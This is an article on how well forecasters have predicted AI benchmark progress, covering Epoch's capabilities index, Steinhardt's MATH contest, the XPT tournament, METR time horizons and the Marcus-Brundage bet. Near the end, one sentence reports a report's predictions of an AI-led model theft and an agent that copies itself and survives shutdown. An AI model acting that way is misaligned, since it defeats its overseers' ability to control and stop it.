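The index would look fairly smooth even if progress were uneven, partly because its formula stretches the ends of each benchmark's scale, so a rise from 1% to 5% counts as much as one from 50% to 84% on the same test. The trend also follows only record-setting models, so it can't go down. Finally, Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' own results, counting a benchmark as harder if capable models can't score highly on it. If a different formula related capability to scores, the same results might produce a line that bends.

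None of this guarantees a constant pace, and Epoch AI itself calls extending the trend a "naive forecast". It estimates that the best value rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards, though the early values are very uncertain. A forecaster in April 2024 who started from GPT-4 Turbo's value of 127.6 and added 8 points a year would have predicted about 147 for September 2026. OpenAI's o3 reached that level in April 2025, more than sixteen months earlier. The faster growth roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more training by trial and error. It raised scores on many benchmarks at once, so averaging would not have prevented the forecaster's error.

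Comparing the index with ARC-AGI-3 or FrontierMath also exaggerates how erratic single tests are. Designers want tests that current models fail, so scores start near zero, where a trend is hardest to see. People then talk most about the tests on which scores rise fastest. The 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues studied are a fairer sample because they include many established tests, but only 18 of them followed the simple pattern. The tasks in *EdgeBench* are less typical because its designers looked for tasks that no current model could complete perfectly.

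An accurate forecast of the index would still leave a wide range of possible scores on any one test. Epoch's index is 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 161.6 for Claude Opus 5, but they scored 7.8% and 30.2% respectively on ARC-AGI-3. Fable 5 has a slightly higher index than Opus 5 but did worse on that test. A model's index can also vary by field. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has an index of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where it trails Fable 5.1.

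The gap is even larger for someone who wants to know about a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest index values, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

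## Forecasting contests on named AI results

The April forecasts for the capabilities index and ARC-AGI-3 each came from a line through two scores. People can also consider what laboratories are working on and how a test is built, and forecasting contests encourage this by rewarding accuracy. The organizers name the task and write the resolution rule, so an expert doesn't have to guess which task a company will choose, as she would have had to with *Jeopardy!*. She still has to judge how fast the technology will improve and whether somebody will publish a result before the deadline.

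### The first year of the MATH contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, his group's dataset of problems from mathematics competitions. He recruited 60 to 70 people through Hypermind, a forecasting platform, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. They gave probability distributions for the best score any system would reach by June 30 of each of the next four years.

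| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing what happens in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust version (recognizing images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025.

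The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model announced on June 30, 2022, the day of the first deadline. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), it raised the best score from 7% to 50% in one step. The forecast of 12.7% was therefore nearly six points too high on June 29 and 38 points too low a day later. If Google had waited until July, the forecasters would have seemed fairly accurate for another year. They would still have been wrong about the pace, because a score they expected in 2025 had arrived three years early.

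The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average prize was about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Its members used software without that limit, and they thought there was about a 75% chance that the best MATH score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

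Averaging the four benchmarks would have reduced the forecast error only slightly. The average forecast was 53.3% and the average result was 64.9%, a miss of 11.6 points, compared with an average miss of 13.5 points on individual benchmarks. MATH accounted for most of the error, and the robust image test was the only benchmark where the result was lower than forecast.

### The second year

Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022 for the following June, and they were much better. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again put MMLU far too low, although they had a month more information. Steinhardt had already warned that their MMLU median of 72.5% was below the 74.2% he expected from combining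 two published methods.

He had written down his reasons, so he could also check whether he had been right by luck. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and estimated how many points each might add. Most of them did contribute, but he had forgotten that developers also train larger models on more data. Two forecasts over one year aren't much of a record, but they suggest that someone who follows the field closely can forecast a named score over that period.

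Even here the rules affected the answer. The paper that reported 69.6% also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but that score didn't count because the method used training data the rules excluded. Soon after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether such a result should count. An online comment from early 2022 had ruled out calculators, but the text of Steinhardt's question may not have repeated the ban.

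One of the readers had taken part in two of these contests but stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Like Ferrucci's team in 2008, he had test results that would have made the forecast easy, but he was not free to use them.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on earlier questions. Participants worked through four stages of deliberation (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*) and could revise their forecasts after arguing with people who disagreed.

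By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
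| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, both close to the worst possible. A 1% forecast for *Jeopardy!* was sensible because the choice of task was unpredictable, but that doesn't excuse the Olympiad forecasts, since the tournament's organizers had named the competition.

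The superforecasters were clearly too pessimistic about language models, but that single mistake may explain all four misses, since all four outcomes depended on better language models. The misses are therefore weaker evidence against the superforecasters than four independent misses would be. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' would imply about 1 in 500. If the Olympiad result guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be the chance of the Olympiad result alone, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

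Steinhardt found that in the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for accuracy on the MATH benchmark in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50%. They had apparently missed this result at first, and they later raised their forecasts. The experts may simply have heard about it sooner.

The experts' more accurate forecasts on AI don't prove that they understood their field better. They expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and this made them less accurate in climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the median forecasts were 600,000 tons from the experts and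 320,000 from the superforecasters. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Cheap hydrogen and carbon capture also require someone to build and pay for large plants, while an AI company can run a benchmark on a model it has already trained.

### Fifteen problems and a measure of many tasks

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, on new topics every month or so. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, panelists forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The institute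 says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, since later problem sets can't lower the best score.

A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 14% meant solving about two and 33% meant five. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved two that no model had solved before.

Luck could explain some of the miss. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more of the 15 about 5% of the time. If five such models took the test and their results were independent, at least one would do so about 22% of the time. A forecast of the best score is partly an "any" forecast, because every new model or problem set adds another chance for a lucky result.

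The panel's later question about time horizons depended much less on a few problems. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, gives models software tasks of many different lengths, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. The 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026:

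| | Longest 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Record when the survey opened | 1.5 hours |
| Median forecasts for the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) |
| Record on May 8 | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The experts' median implies the record doubling about every seven months. It doubled 18 days after the survey opened, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's forecast was too low before the survey closed. A further rise of 10% would take the record to the experts' figure with more than seven months left. Some panelists may have answered after May 8, which would make the medians look better than they were.

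A forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence had a similar experience with METR's 50% time horizon. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that the forecast, made in mid-January for the whole year, was clearly too low by early March. By summer, a prediction that AI systems wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, but this was harder to judge than the forecaster had first assumed.

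### Errors in the same direction

Forecasts were too low for MATH, for 15 programming problems and, as far as anyone can tell so far, for a measure that combines many software tasks. If these errors were unrelated accidents, the forecast for the combined measure should have been much closer. The errors seem likely to share a cause, which could lie in the technology or in the forecasters.

General caution doesn't fully explain why forecasters underestimated benchmark progress. People may start from the latest published score and hesitate to move far from it, but cautious forecasters should underestimate everything, and these didn't. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a prize contest and found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.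 These errors canceled out, leaving no overall bias, much as they did for the 2016 milestones. Results on Steinhardt's robust image test and the climate questions were also below the forecasts.

Outdated starting points are another possible cause of forecasting errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, partly based on data from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the old data explain a small part of the miss.

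That leaves the pace of language models themselves, which fits most of the misses. If so, forecasters who expect fast progress should do better on many benchmarks at once. The same survey offers a rough test, because half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
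| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were nearly exact, one was too high and two were too low. For the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the typical miss was ten points, but the average forecast was less than seven points below the average result. Breadth helped more here than in the 2021 contest because the errors were in both directions.

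The comparison is loose because these forecasters also had later data, and some knew that a new OpenAI model had already raised several of the scores. Within the survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts but were no more accurate than the rest. Expecting fast AI progress in general may therefore keep a forecaster from erring in the same direction on every benchmark, without helping her predict which one will change most.

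A forecast of a named result, such as the top score on Cybench, also depends on other people's decisions, including whether companies publish their scores. Some respondents expected companies to withhold high scores, because a model that does well at hacking contests attracts scrutiny. These respondents may have judged the technology correctly but misjudged what companies would publish.

### Intervals that are too narrow

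A forecaster who is unsure of the pace can give a wide range, but few people make it wide enough. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each question, he wanted a range that they were 90% sure would contain the true answer. One question was what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

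Carlini (2025) points out in *AI forecasting retrospective* that at most half of the respondents can be right on that question, whatever the outcome, because no single value lies inside more than half of their ranges. If the ranges really had a 90% chance of being right, about 90% of them should contain the true value on average. Anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving the range "0 to 100%". Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected a great deal from AI and among those who expected little. He had not graded the answers in February 2025 because the first group of questions concerns 2027.

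His respondents had no prize to win, but specialists with incentives had a milder version of the same problem. The tournament's AI experts and Steinhardt had almost the same median forecast for the 2024 MATH score, about 80%. The experts put their 95th percentile at 95%, and Steinhardt put his at 97.5%. A year later, the Metaculus crowd gave a 15% chance that the score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed Steinhardt's. Results should exceed a calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile 5% of the time. Steinhardt credits practice for his wider range.

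### Eight tasks out of ten

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, the AI critic, and Miles Brundage, who had collected the forecasts about Go, made a bet on a small class of tasks. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

The two men would expect ordinary adults to manage the first four tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning an unfamiliar video game within hours. Two more, writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, need professional skill. The other four would be hard for even the most capable people. These are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The two men left out physical tasks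 because they didn't want the result to depend on advances in robots.

The odds are ten to one: if Brundage loses, he owes $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus owes $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage should want the bet only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. But both have promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the result affects only who picks the charities. They also warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

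Being allowed two failures helps Brundage less than it seems to, because his forecast still depends on the hardest tasks. Even if all six of the easier tasks were certain to succeed, he would need two of the four hardest to succeed as well. If those four were independent and equally likely, each would need a chance of about 69% to give him a 91% chance overall. If they all succeeded or all failed together, each would need a 91% chance.

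As in the 2016 survey, the criterion is feasibility. The judges shouldn't mark a task as failed merely because nobody has tried it, provided a system could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The 2016 survey allowed far more, a year at a leading laboratory. The tasks also shouldn't require ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage will agree on the judges and give them broad discretion, which the judges will need to interpret terms such as "Nobel-caliber". After a critic raised concerns about the structure of the proof task, Marcus and Brundage softened it to a test on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which the system would have to get right.

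The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. The site's forecasts for single tasks were much higher, at 99% for AI reliably answering questions about a novel and 90% for AI converting proofs. These forecasts don't conflict with the 17%, because their deadline was 2030 and the bet runs only until the end of 2027. They do show that people were confident about the easier tasks, and even one of the hard ones, but still doubted that AI would manage eight. The judges may take months after the bet ends to decide the result.

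### Which questions people ask

Contest organizers look for questions that reasonable people will answer differently, because a question with an obvious answer can't separate good forecasters from bad ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that being right every time about whether the sun will rise is unimpressive. Because organizers choose questions this way, the results are a poor guide to how predictable technology is in general.

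Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.207 on its yes-or-no questions about AI, and rejects a critic's claim that this is close to chance. A forecaster who knew each event's true probability would expect about that score if every probability were either 29% or 71%. A weaker forecaster could get the same score on easier questions. We can't tell from the score alone which of these forecasters the Metaculus crowd resembles. Similarly, the crowd did worse in Prieto's AI contest than on the site's other numerical questions, despite the prizes, and he suggests that the questions may have been harder or may have attracted less careful work.

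The mix of questions can also favor very simple methods. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have failed on MATH, where the best score rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in under a year. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts and probably beat the no-change rule, but it did no better than extending the trend.

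When scores on a new benchmark start near zero, the largest surprises will nearly always be fast progress, which is another source of bias. Someone who forecast a small rise from 6.9% on MATH, for example, could be a few points too high or dozens of points too low.

Unlike contest organizers, people who choose their own predictions are tempted to pick safe ones. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, seems to resist this. Its ten predictions for the coming year include an AI-led theft of a leading company's model and an agent that copies itself and survives being shut down. The report counted two of its ten predictions from 2025 as hits, five as partly right and three as misses. That is a success rate of 20%, or 70% if the partly right predictions count in full. This range is close to that of Japan's Delphi surveys.

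The 38 tournament questions with known answers are also a selected sample, because they had the earliest deadlines. Others are due in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance of that at 1%, and the experts at 9%.
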